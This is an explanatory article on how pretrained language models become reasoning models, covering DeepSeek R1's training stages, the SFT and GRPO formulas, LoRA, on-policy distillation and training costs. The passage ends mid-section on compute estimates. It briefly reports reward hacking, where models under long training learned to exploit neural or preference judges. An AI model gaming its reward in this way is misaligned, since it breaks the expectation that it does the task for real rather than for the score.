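# Turning a pretrained language model into a reasoning model: what a small training step adds, and what follows when the weights are public

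## The claim and the terms it needs

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a large language model. It had trained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). In January 2025 it released R1, which it had made by training the same base model further to work through problems at length. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, compared with 39.2% for V3.

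The further training cost a small fraction of what training the base model had cost. Results like this are the basis for the claim that a small, late training step can be worth more than the huge one before it. People who make this claim mean different things by it, and they disagree about why the step works.

### Terms

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first and usually longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. After each error, the training process slightly adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. V3 has 671 billion of them. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same kind.

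Post-training covers all training after pretraining. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces the word to OpenAI, which brought it into public use with GPT-4 in 2023. The paper lists three post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preference training mostly affects how helpful and agreeable the answers are, and it plays a small part in what follows.

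In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies questions with answers, in this case worked solutions, and the model learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model gets the questions without the solutions and writes several complete attempts at each, called rollouts. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. RLVR needs problems that a program can mark. DeepSeek, for example, left mathematical proofs out of its training set because their correctness is hard to determine. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one, most often through SFT.

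A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long chain of thought, in which it may check a result, give up an approach and try another. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further.

Test scores in this field usually come as pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. DeepSeek estimated it on AIME by drawing 64 answers to each problem and taking the share that were right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If every attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

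pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a problem that a model solves once in twenty tries has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@64 of about 96%. Much of the dispute over reasoning models turns on the distance between those two numbers.

### From prompting to R1

Language models wrote out their working before reasoning models existed. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits Nye and colleagues with an early form, the "scratchpad", where a model wrote intermediate computations, mainly for tasks involving programs. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) then got models to write out their working without further training. They put eight worked examples before each question they gave to PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM reached the best accuracy known at the time on GSM8K, a set of school-level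 word problems, and beat a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 that used a separate answer-checker. The method worked only in sufficiently large models.

In the same year, Zelikman and colleagues turned the prompt into a training method called the Self-Taught Reasoner (*STaR*, 2022). The model tries many problems step by step. When it gets one wrong, the researchers give it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. They fine-tune the model on the reasoning that reaches correct answers, with or without this hint, and then repeat the process. This loop already contains most of RLVR, since the model makes its own attempts, an automatic check grades them, and the model is trained on those that pass. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that the gains match those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger.

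OpenAI announced o1, generally regarded as the first reasoning model, in September 2024. It reported that o1's accuracy on AIME rose with the amount of computing used both in training and on each answer. OpenAI sold access to o1 but did not release the weights. Four months later, DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, under a permissive licence, along with an account of the method. R1 was trained through a sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning stages, and it scored within a point of o1 on AIME 2024.

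### Three readings of the claim

"Worth more" can refer to gain per unit of compute. This is better measured at the margin, by comparing how much the next unit of compute would improve the model if the developer used it for more pretraining or for post-training. Comparing average gains is unfair to pretraining. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero, a version that had reinforcement learning alone, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% at the start to 77.9% at the end. Per unit of compute, that gain of about 62 points is far larger than the 15.6 points that came with the base model. But this calculation includes all the compute that taught the base model languages, facts and code, and measures the result only in points on one mathematics contest.

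The claim can also mean that the step improves results on given tests more than a large increase in pretraining would. An early example is the comparison of STaR with a model 30 times larger. An improvement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match it. This factor depends heavily on the test. From V3 to R1, the rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 1134 to 2029. The score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 24.9 to 30.1, and the score on a Chinese counterpart fell. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses faults from real software projects, the score rose from 42.0 to 49.2, a modest gain that DeepSeek attributes to having done little reinforcement learning on such tasks. A factor calculated on AIME would not apply to any of these tests. V3 had also been through ordinary post-training, so the difference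 between its results and R1's measures what reasoning training adds to a finished chat model. The difference between the base model and R1 is larger.

The claim can also be about value to users. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, reports a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that most of the improvement in two successive Claude models came from post-training. Lambert compares this to Formula 1, where teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then gain more over the season from aerodynamics and other changes than they gained from the new chassis. He is probably right about what users notice, but a model can become much more useful without becoming much more capable. From R1-Zero to the finished R1, the AIME score rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%, while the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often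 an automatic judge prefers the model's replies to general requests, rose from 24.7 to 87.6.

On any of these readings, the reinforcement learning step cannot replace the base model. Their contributions behave more like factors in a product than terms in a sum, although this is an analogy and not a fitted equation. When either is close to zero, increasing the other has little effect, so a developer cannot count on making up for less pretraining with more reinforcement learning. RLVR learns from the model's own rollouts, and as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, a problem on which no rollout succeeds leaves nothing to reinforce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a formal proof by Davis and Recht that a family of such algorithms makes no progress if the base model cannot produce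 any correct answer.

Failed attempts support this. Zelikman and colleagues could not get their loop started with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, even on arithmetic. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer and did not improve meaningfully on AIME. The company saw gains when it moved to models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. But it later raised Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, to 22.3% on AIME 2024, where Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scored 7.9%. What a model learned in pretraining seems to matter more than its number of parameters. The same post-training also achieves more with a stronger base model, which is how Lambert explains why the largest companies are still building huge computing clusters.

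### Four explanations of the gain

Lambert holds that post-training elicits valuable behaviours that the base model already has, by extracting and amplifying them. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites Gandhi and colleagues, who observed two such behaviours, backtracking and self-checking, in base models, and Venhoff and colleagues, who concluded that reasoning models mainly learn when to use them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a small test on 29 GSM8K problems that a base model of 1.5 billion parameters got wrong when it always chose the likeliest next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The original base model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts. GSM8K is easy by current standards, however, and the result may not hold for problems at the limit of a model's ability.

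The strongest version of this view comes from Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford thesis. It describes s1, an experiment that fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. About half of the solutions ended in a wrong answer, so the model can hardly have learned correct mathematics from them. Yang infers that the reasoning ability was already latent in the weights and that pretraining limits what any later training can achieve. He likens this to the "superficial alignment hypothesis" of an earlier paper, LIMA, which says that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it a format. Lambert agrees that such training elicits existing ability but rejects the word "superficial". He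 thinks a base model has changed in more than style if it learns from some mathematics problems to write out full chains of thought and then scores higher on a range of reasoning tests.

The opposing view is that the training step creates ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves a model on small sub-tasks it can already solve and so builds long chains of reasoning that were absent from the base model. This is plausible because small gains compound. If a model gets each step of a ten-step solution right 80% of the time, it completes the solution in about 11% of attempts, but at 98% per step it succeeds in about 82%. With enough steps, the initial success rate is so low that no realistic amount of sampling would produce a correct solution, and whether the trained model has a new skill or a sharper old one becomes partly a matter of definition. *Curriculum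 Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* proposes a working test. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays the same, training has only made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. If the model can now solve problems that it previously failed in the same large number of attempts, training has expanded the range of problems it can solve.

Some researchers look for new ability inside the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies internal features that RLVR appears to construct from scratch, but its examples are modest. One feature responds to the phrase that announces a final answer, another to "we can write" before an equation, and another to headings such as "Determine the angles". These are ways of presenting a solution, so someone who thinks RLVR elicits existing ability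 could accept all of them. DeepSeek's paper contains both views. It says DeepSeek skipped SFT in R1-Zero partly in the hope of "novel reasoning capabilities", and it concludes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

A third possibility is that the ability comes from a stronger teacher model. The s1 experiment leaves this possibility open because its 1,000 worked solutions came from Google's Gemini. The researchers also started with a model that already had instruction training, rather than a base model. The *Reward Modeling* review reports a finding that distillation from a stronger teacher raises pass@k where reinforcement learning often does not, which suggests that distillation adds something new to the model. DeepSeek compared the two methods on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model of 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than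 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when fine-tuned on R1's outputs instead.

Pretraining data can also include a teacher model's output without the developer noticing. DeepSeek says that the web pages in V3's pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it did not add them on purpose, and that the base model may have gained knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek experimented with Qwen2-Math-7B partly to control for this. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, before o1 existed, so its training data could not have included a reasoning model's output, but it still improved in the experiment.

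Finally, part of the gain may come from how the models are tested. The best-known worry is contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data. DeepSeek concedes that variants of test questions may have passed its filters, so it tested R1 on the AIME of 2025, which appeared after training. R1 solved 75% of the problems and V3 about 22%, so contamination cannot account for most of that gap. Formatting can also affect scores, because a strict marking program gives no credit for a correct number in the wrong place. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* finds that short runs of reinforcement learning mostly teach the model such formatting and make it more consistent. Answer length also makes comparisons uneven. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of working on average and GPT-4o, a conventional OpenAI model, wrote 711, so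 one attempt by each does not use the same amount of computing. DeepSeek replies that extra attempts do not close the gap. A majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. The *Reward Modeling* review describes a current consensus that reinforcement learning improves selection among existing behaviours where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

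### What goes out with the weights

The disagreement matters in practice once base weights are public. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama models, whose weights Meta had released, on R1's outputs. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 70.0% on AIME 2024, a result Meta could not have found by testing the model it released. DeepSeek also warns that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its built-in safety protections.

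How much a developer should worry about this depends on which explanation is right. If the step elicits ability already present in the base weights, anyone who downloads them may be able to bring it out with a few processors and some suitable problems. If the ability comes from a teacher, they also need access to a stronger model's outputs, which the publisher of the base model may not control. If long reinforcement learning creates the ability, the training may be too expensive for most of them. If the gain is an artefact of testing, they would get little of use. Where the step is cheap and the gain is real, a developer who releases base weights also releases the abilities others can later develop from them. The developer has to judge the extent of those abilities before the release, because the copies cannot be recalled.

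## How the training step works

A developer can turn a base model into a reasoning model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions or by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The best-documented methods combine the two.

### Learning from worked solutions

Worked solutions can come from people, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of R1 in Nature, objects to relying on people because their solutions are slow to collect and a model that imitates them is unlikely to do better than people. Developers therefore often have a model write many solutions and keep only the good ones, a method called rejection sampling.

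*DeepSeek-R1*, the longer version of the paper, describes DeepSeek's filters. The company sampled several answers to each problem and kept the correct ones. For mathematics it used SymPy, a software library for algebra, to compare each result with the reference answer. Other rules removed answers that repeated themselves or mixed languages. Where no rule could determine whether an answer was correct, DeepSeek used V3 to judge it against the reference answer.

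Programming problems took more work. DeepSeek collected 5,151 from Codeforces and 2,504 from a similar site, AtCoder, but neither site publishes its tests, so the company had an older model write programs that generate tests. It then threw out any test that a known correct program failed, and kept the remaining tests that caught errors in known incorrect programs.

Such filters mostly check a solution's final answer and form, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer can get through. This may matter less than it seems, since the s1 model improved even though many of the worked solutions it was trained on were wrong.

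The model then learns to reproduce the solutions that remain. Training makes the following quantity, the SFT loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the problem, y_t is the token at position t of the solution, and y_<t is all the solution's tokens before it. π_θ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to a token in that position. For each token in the solution, the training program looks up the probability the model gave it and adds a penalty to the loss that grows as that probability falls. A token with a probability of 90% adds about 0.1, one at 50% adds 0.7, and one at 1% adds 4.6. Pretraining uses the same loss on ordinary text. In SFT, developers usually leave the problem's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write solutions and not problems.

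Copying a solution takes much less computation than discovering one. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has to write a hundred answers on average to find a correct one, and it writes each answer token by token. When a teacher supplies the solution, the computer can process all of its tokens at once. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, reports that generating rollouts, the answers a model writes during training, is consistently the main bottleneck in reinforcement learning. A copied solution also carries more information, because every token in it is a target, whereas a checker returns one mark for a whole answer. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. Its later supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set for R1 had about 800,000 examples. This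 comparison leaves out the resources used to make the teacher.

During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model always continues text that the teacher wrote, but when it works alone it continues its own text. After an early mistake, it may be in a position that no training example covered. Researchers call this problem exposure bias. Reinforcement learning avoids it because the model trains on its own attempts.

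### Learning from marked attempts

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). "Policy" means the model being trained. The usual algorithm until then was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second model, the critic, to predict how well an answer will score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that the critic is another copy of the language model to keep in memory. Predicting the score is also hard when the chain of thought is long, because the model may later reverse what it has written, so a partial answer gives little indication of the final score. GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the average score of several answers to the same question.

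GRPO's main advantage seems to be that it needs fewer computing resources. DeepSeek compared it with PPO on a set of mathematics problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting, but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. R1's results therefore probably depend more on the base model, the problems and the amount of training than on the choice of algorithm.

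A round of GRPO starts with the model writing a group of answers to each question. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek drew 16 answers per question.

A program then marks each answer. R1-Zero received two equally weighted rewards, an accuracy reward for a correct result and a format reward for putting its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning because it had found that a model under long training learns to exploit such a judge, which is known as reward hacking. Rule-based marking can still reward guesses. The 22,000 science questions in DeepSeek's training set were multiple choice with four to eight options, so pure guessing would earn the accuracy reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

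The program next compares each answer with the rest of its group. If the rewards are r_1 to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that the model writes 8 answers, 2 of them are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

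Rare results get the largest advantages, positive or negative. If only one of the 8 answers is correct, it gets +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If 7 are correct, each gets +0.38 and the one wrong answer gets −2.65. Because the program divides by the standard deviation, questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves get more weight than they would if it only subtracted the mean.

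Training then changes the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. In the Nature version, Guo and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as an average, over all questions and all answers in each group, of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_i

The ratio ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The two models differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 batches and updated the model after each batch. By the last batch, the model had changed 15 times since it wrote the answers.

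The clip function keeps ρ_i within a band around 1, so that one batch of answers cannot change the model too much. With ε = 0.2, a correct answer stops adding to the objective once it has become 20% more probable. DeepSeek set ε to 10 for R1's first reinforcement stage, which lets an answer become 11 times as probable before it reaches the upper limit. The lower limit, −9, has no effect because a ratio of probabilities is never negative. DeepSeek reports that a tighter limit cut off the training signal for many tokens and made the model worse, and that too loose a limit can make training unstable.

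The last term limits drift from an earlier version of the model, the reference. D_i is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

D_i = π_ref(o_i | q) / π_θ(o_i | q) − log(π_ref(o_i | q) / π_θ(o_i | q)) − 1

where q is the question and o_i the answer. D_i is zero when both models give the answer the same probability and positive otherwise. If the current model finds an answer twice as probable as the reference does, D_i is about 0.19. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, so the penalty in that case is about 0.0002, next to advantages of around 1. It also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. R1-Zero was therefore free to move a long way from the base model as long as it moved gradually. Some researchers now drop the penalty altogether, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models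 to use tools for mathematics.

Developers often apply the ratio and the clipping to each token separately, but give every token in an answer the same advantage. This assigns credit crudely, because if an answer goes wrong only in the last line, training also makes its sound opening less probable. Over many answers this tends to even out, because sound steps appear more often in answers that succeed. Some versions, including the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*, also average over the tokens of each answer. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is then penalized a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, which may be one reason why answers grow longer under this kind of training.

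### Why the base model has to succeed sometimes

If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a small constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero. The group then affects training only through the slight pull of the KL penalty. R1-Zero's training also rewarded the use of the right tags, so a group of wrong answers could still teach the model to use them, but nothing about the problem.

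A model's pass@16 on a problem is the chance that a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct answer. At a success rate of 1%, pass@16 is about 15%, so roughly one group in seven contains a correct answer to reinforce. At 0.01%, it is 0.16%, or one group in about 625, and the developer must generate about 10,000 answers to find a correct one. Both success rates look like failure on an ordinary test, but the lower one requires almost a hundred times as many groups to find a correct answer.

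Problems can also be too easy. At a success rate of 99%, all 16 answers are correct in about 85% of groups, and the model again learns nothing from those groups. Developers therefore select problems by how often the model solves them. Xiaomi, for example, used pass rates to remove tasks that were too easy or unreliably marked from its terminal-based training.

R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6% on AIME was easily high enough by this standard. On a problem with that success rate, 93% of groups would include a correct answer. Success rates varied widely across problems, and there were surely some that the base model almost never solved. But progress on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones that need the same steps, so a problem that gives no signal at the start may give some later.

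Developers can also raise the success rate before post-training begins. Xiaomi trained the base model of MiMo-V2-Flash on 27 trillion tokens, and between the 22nd and 26th trillion it added more code and made about 5% of the data synthetic reasoning examples. The base model scored 35.3% on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 when the prompt contained two worked examples, compared with 21.6% for the base model of DeepSeek-V3.1. The two models differ in many other ways, so the reasoning data may explain only part of the gap. Recent base models have often had some reasoning training already, and a developer who starts from one of these benefits from that training.

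With SFT, a model can learn from a worked solution to a problem it has never solved, because the loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the solution's tokens. This makes SFT the natural place to start with a weak base model.

### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone. The prompt contained instructions to reason first and then answer, with each part in its own tags, but no advice on how to reason. For R1, DeepSeek used tens of thousands of reasoning questions, including 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 from programming contests.

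As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer answers and more often checked its work or tried another approach. At one point it began using "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step, which DeepSeek calls an "aha moment". DeepSeek rewarded only correct results and the required format, so it presents these changes as the model's own development. However, DeepSeek itself caused one of the steepest changes. After 8,200 steps it doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the average length jumped.

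R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To fix this, DeepSeek built a small "cold start" set of a few thousand examples for SFT. It had R1-Zero attempt reasoning problems and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it did this mainly to improve the user's experience. It had the model reason in the first person because users find this more engaging, but warns that the style may lead them to trust the model more than they should.

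Fine-tuning on this set produced a model that followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small size of the set. Still, a few thousand examples closed most of the gap between the base model's 15.6% and R1-Zero's score, whereas R1-Zero had needed millions of attempts to discover how to write such solutions.

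DeepSeek next ran another stage of reinforcement learning, which raised the AIME score to 74.0%. The settings were much the same as for R1-Zero, but DeepSeek added a reward based on the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. This reward made the model slightly worse at solving problems, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer to read text in a single language.

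DeepSeek then used the model from this stage to generate solutions for a much larger SFT set. It again kept only correct answers, and this time also removed chains of thought with long paragraphs or blocks of code. The set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Mathematics and code made up three quarters of it. About 178,000 examples covered general tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and DeepSeek took some of these from V3's training data. Fine-tuning on this set raised R1's scores on general writing and practical programming.

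The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek kept rule-based rewards for reasoning problems and used two neural reward models for general requests. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek added the general requests and the preference rewards only for the last 400 steps, because longer training against the preference model led to reward hacking. This stage mainly improved how well R1 followed instructions and how highly automatic judges rated its answers.

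Most of the reasoning text in this sequence came from earlier versions of R1. Reinforcement learning produced solutions that worked, and SFT trained the next version on cleaned-up versions of them. People supplied the problems, the checks and some editing. A developer who wants to repeat the process without R1-Zero has to run the long reinforcement stage again or find another source of solutions, such as R1, whose weights DeepSeek released.

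### Training a small addition to the weights

Both SFT and GRPO can change every weight in the model, but doing so takes far more memory than running the model. For each weight, the training program must also store a gradient, which it uses to adjust the weight, and usually two running averages of past gradients. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids the need for most of this extra memory.

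A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W′ = W + (α / r) B A

The A in this formula is a matrix, not the advantage in GRPO. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often between 8 and 64, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B. B starts out as all zeros, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins.

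W contains d × k numbers, while A and B together contain r × (d + k). For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, W has 16,777,216 numbers and a LoRA of rank 16 has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. A typical model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, so if the developer adapts two such matrices in each layer, LoRA trains about 8.4 million parameters, or 0.1% of the model. At two bytes per parameter, these take up 17 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model itself. After training, the developer can add the product of A and B to W, and the model then runs as fast as before.

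The low rank lets training change each matrix in only r independent directions, so LoRA works well when the required change needs few directions. If reasoning training mostly brings out abilities that the weights already support, a small addition might be enough. Teaching the model a large body of new facts would be more likely to exceed the addition's capacity.

LoRA saves much more memory than computation. Every token still has to pass through the whole model, and in GRPO the model still has to generate all of its rollouts. But the memory savings let people train on fewer or cheaper processors. They can also switch off the added weights and use the original model as the reference for GRPO's KL penalty, without keeping a second copy in memory.

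### Merging specialist teachers

R1's developers tried to teach one model mathematics, code and general conversation through a series of shared training stages. Xiaomi describes a common problem with this approach, a see-saw effect in which training that improves one skill makes another worse. In 2026, several developers addressed this by training a separate specialist model for each field, then combining their skills in one student model through on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers, and a teacher model grades every token.

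MiMo-V2-Flash, an open-weight model with 309 billion parameters, went through three stages. Xiaomi first fine-tuned the base model on millions of examples. From there it trained specialist teachers, most of them by reinforcement learning, for mathematics, coding, web search, safety and other fields. In the last stage the student wrote answers to problems from every field, and the teacher for each field supplied an advantage for each token:

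A_t = log( π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_student(y_t | x, y_<t) )

Suppose the student generates a token it gave a probability of 30%. If the teacher gives that token 60%, the advantage is log 2, or +0.69, and training makes the token more probable. If the student gave a token 20% and the teacher gives it 2%, the advantage is −2.3. Training on these advantages lowers the KL divergence between the student and the teacher.

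*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey, describes the method as a one-line change to GRPO that replaces the group-relative advantage with this ratio. The student learns much faster as a result, because GRPO gives an 8,000-token answer one score for all its tokens, whereas a teacher scores each token separately. The student can also learn from problems it has not solved, because the teacher's probabilities differ from its own even when all of its answers are wrong. The teacher still had to learn the skill somewhere, though, so a non-zero success rate is still necessary at an earlier stage. The method also improves on SFT because the teacher corrects the student in situations that the student actually gets into.

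Xiaomi published the student's scores before and after this stage, along with the score of the best teacher for each test. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, BrowseComp contains questions that require long web searches, and Arena-Hard uses an automatic judge to compare answers.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
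| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student matched its teachers in mathematics and programming, where the differences of less than a point in either direction are probably noise. But Xiaomi overstates the result when it claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance across all domains. On BrowseComp, the student closed less than a third of the gap to its teacher, and its creative writing got worse. The best "teacher" for creative writing was the student itself before this stage, so the see-saw effect has not entirely gone away.

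If a student only imitates its teachers, their ability may also limit its own. Xiaomi therefore added a weighted ordinary reward for correct results, such as GRPO's advantage, to the teacher's signal. It also suggests putting the merged student back through specialist training to produce better teachers for the next round. For a later model, MiMo-V2.5, the company included a frozen copy of the student among the teachers. On some prompts, the other teachers would push the student far from its current behavior, and the copy keeps its behavior from changing much, as the KL penalty does in GRPO.

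DeepSeek adopted the same approach for V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company kept most of its earlier pipeline but replaced the reinforcement stage that had mixed all fields together with on-policy distillation. It trained each specialist with SFT and then GRPO, and merged more than ten of them into one student. The student minimises a weighted sum of its divergences from the teachers:

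L(θ) = Σ_i w_i D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_i)

where π_i is teacher i and w_i its weight. DeepSeek also trained specialists with different penalties for length, so that the finished model offers three levels of reasoning effort.

The two companies differ in how they compare student and teacher. Xiaomi's formula uses only the token that the student wrote, which takes little compute but gives a noisy estimate of the divergence. DeepSeek found that such estimates often make training unstable, so it compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, more than 100,000 of them, at each position. Storing all these probabilities for every teacher would take too much space, so DeepSeek saves the output of the teacher's last internal layer and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them.

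*Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model for engineering tasks with four specialist teachers. Its developers take a middle course, keeping the teacher's 32 most probable tokens and grouping the rest. They also measure the divergence in the opposite direction from DeepSeek. Their version penalises the student for giving too little probability to text that the teacher would write, whereas DeepSeek's mainly penalises it for writing text to which the teacher gives low probability.

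*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists two more models with similar recipes, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. It also says that every such recipe must specify which teacher is relevant to a given problem, how much weight that teacher gets, and what to do when teachers conflict.

On-policy distillation also requires more access to the teacher than SFT does. A developer can fine-tune on a teacher's solutions with only the text, which customers of a closed model can collect if the provider shows the model's reasoning. Grading a student's tokens requires the probabilities the teacher assigns to them, and in practice the developer usually needs the teacher's weights to get these. DeepSeek and Xiaomi trained their own teachers. A developer who cannot afford to train one can use an open-weight reasoning model instead, most easily one that divides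 text into the same tokens as the student.

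## Published training reports: costs and gains

Most public figures on the cost of reasoning training come from the developers who did the training. Their reports are like medical case reports, but describe a model before and after training instead of a patient before and after treatment. R1 is the best-documented large case. Universities and smaller companies have since described much cheaper runs, including one that cost $9.

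### What R1 cost

DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost in September 2025, in the supplement to its Nature paper. Guo and colleagues counted processor-hours on the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and assumed a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 processors, or 101,000 processor-hours, at a cost of $202,000. Creating the SFT data took another 5,000 processor-hours, and training R1 took 41,000. The total was 147,000 processor-hours, or $294,000.

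The base model, V3, had already cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Epoch AI, which researches the computing used in AI, had earlier put V3's pretraining at 2.66 million H800 hours, or $5.3 million at the same hourly price. Reasoning training therefore added about 5.5% to the processor time. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports much higher estimates for V3, from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The highest estimates presumably include processor purchases, salaries and earlier research, and a fair comparison would also count these for R1.

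The first $202,000 paid for R1-Zero, which made nearly all of the gain on AIME, scoring 77.9% against the base model's 15.6%. The other $92,000 went mainly into making the model easier to use, and it lost some ability in the process. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Guo and colleagues report 75.8% for R1-Zero and 71.5% for the finished R1. On the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, the score fell from 88.1% to 78.8%. R1 was still far ahead of V3, which scored 59.1% and 43.2% on these two tests. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, V3 and R1 differed by only 2.3 points.

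### Redoing Epoch AI's estimate

Eight months before DeepSeek gave a price, Epoch AI estimated one from the first version of the R1 paper. It measured computing in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and its formula for R1-Zero amounts to

compute = answers × tokens per answer × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

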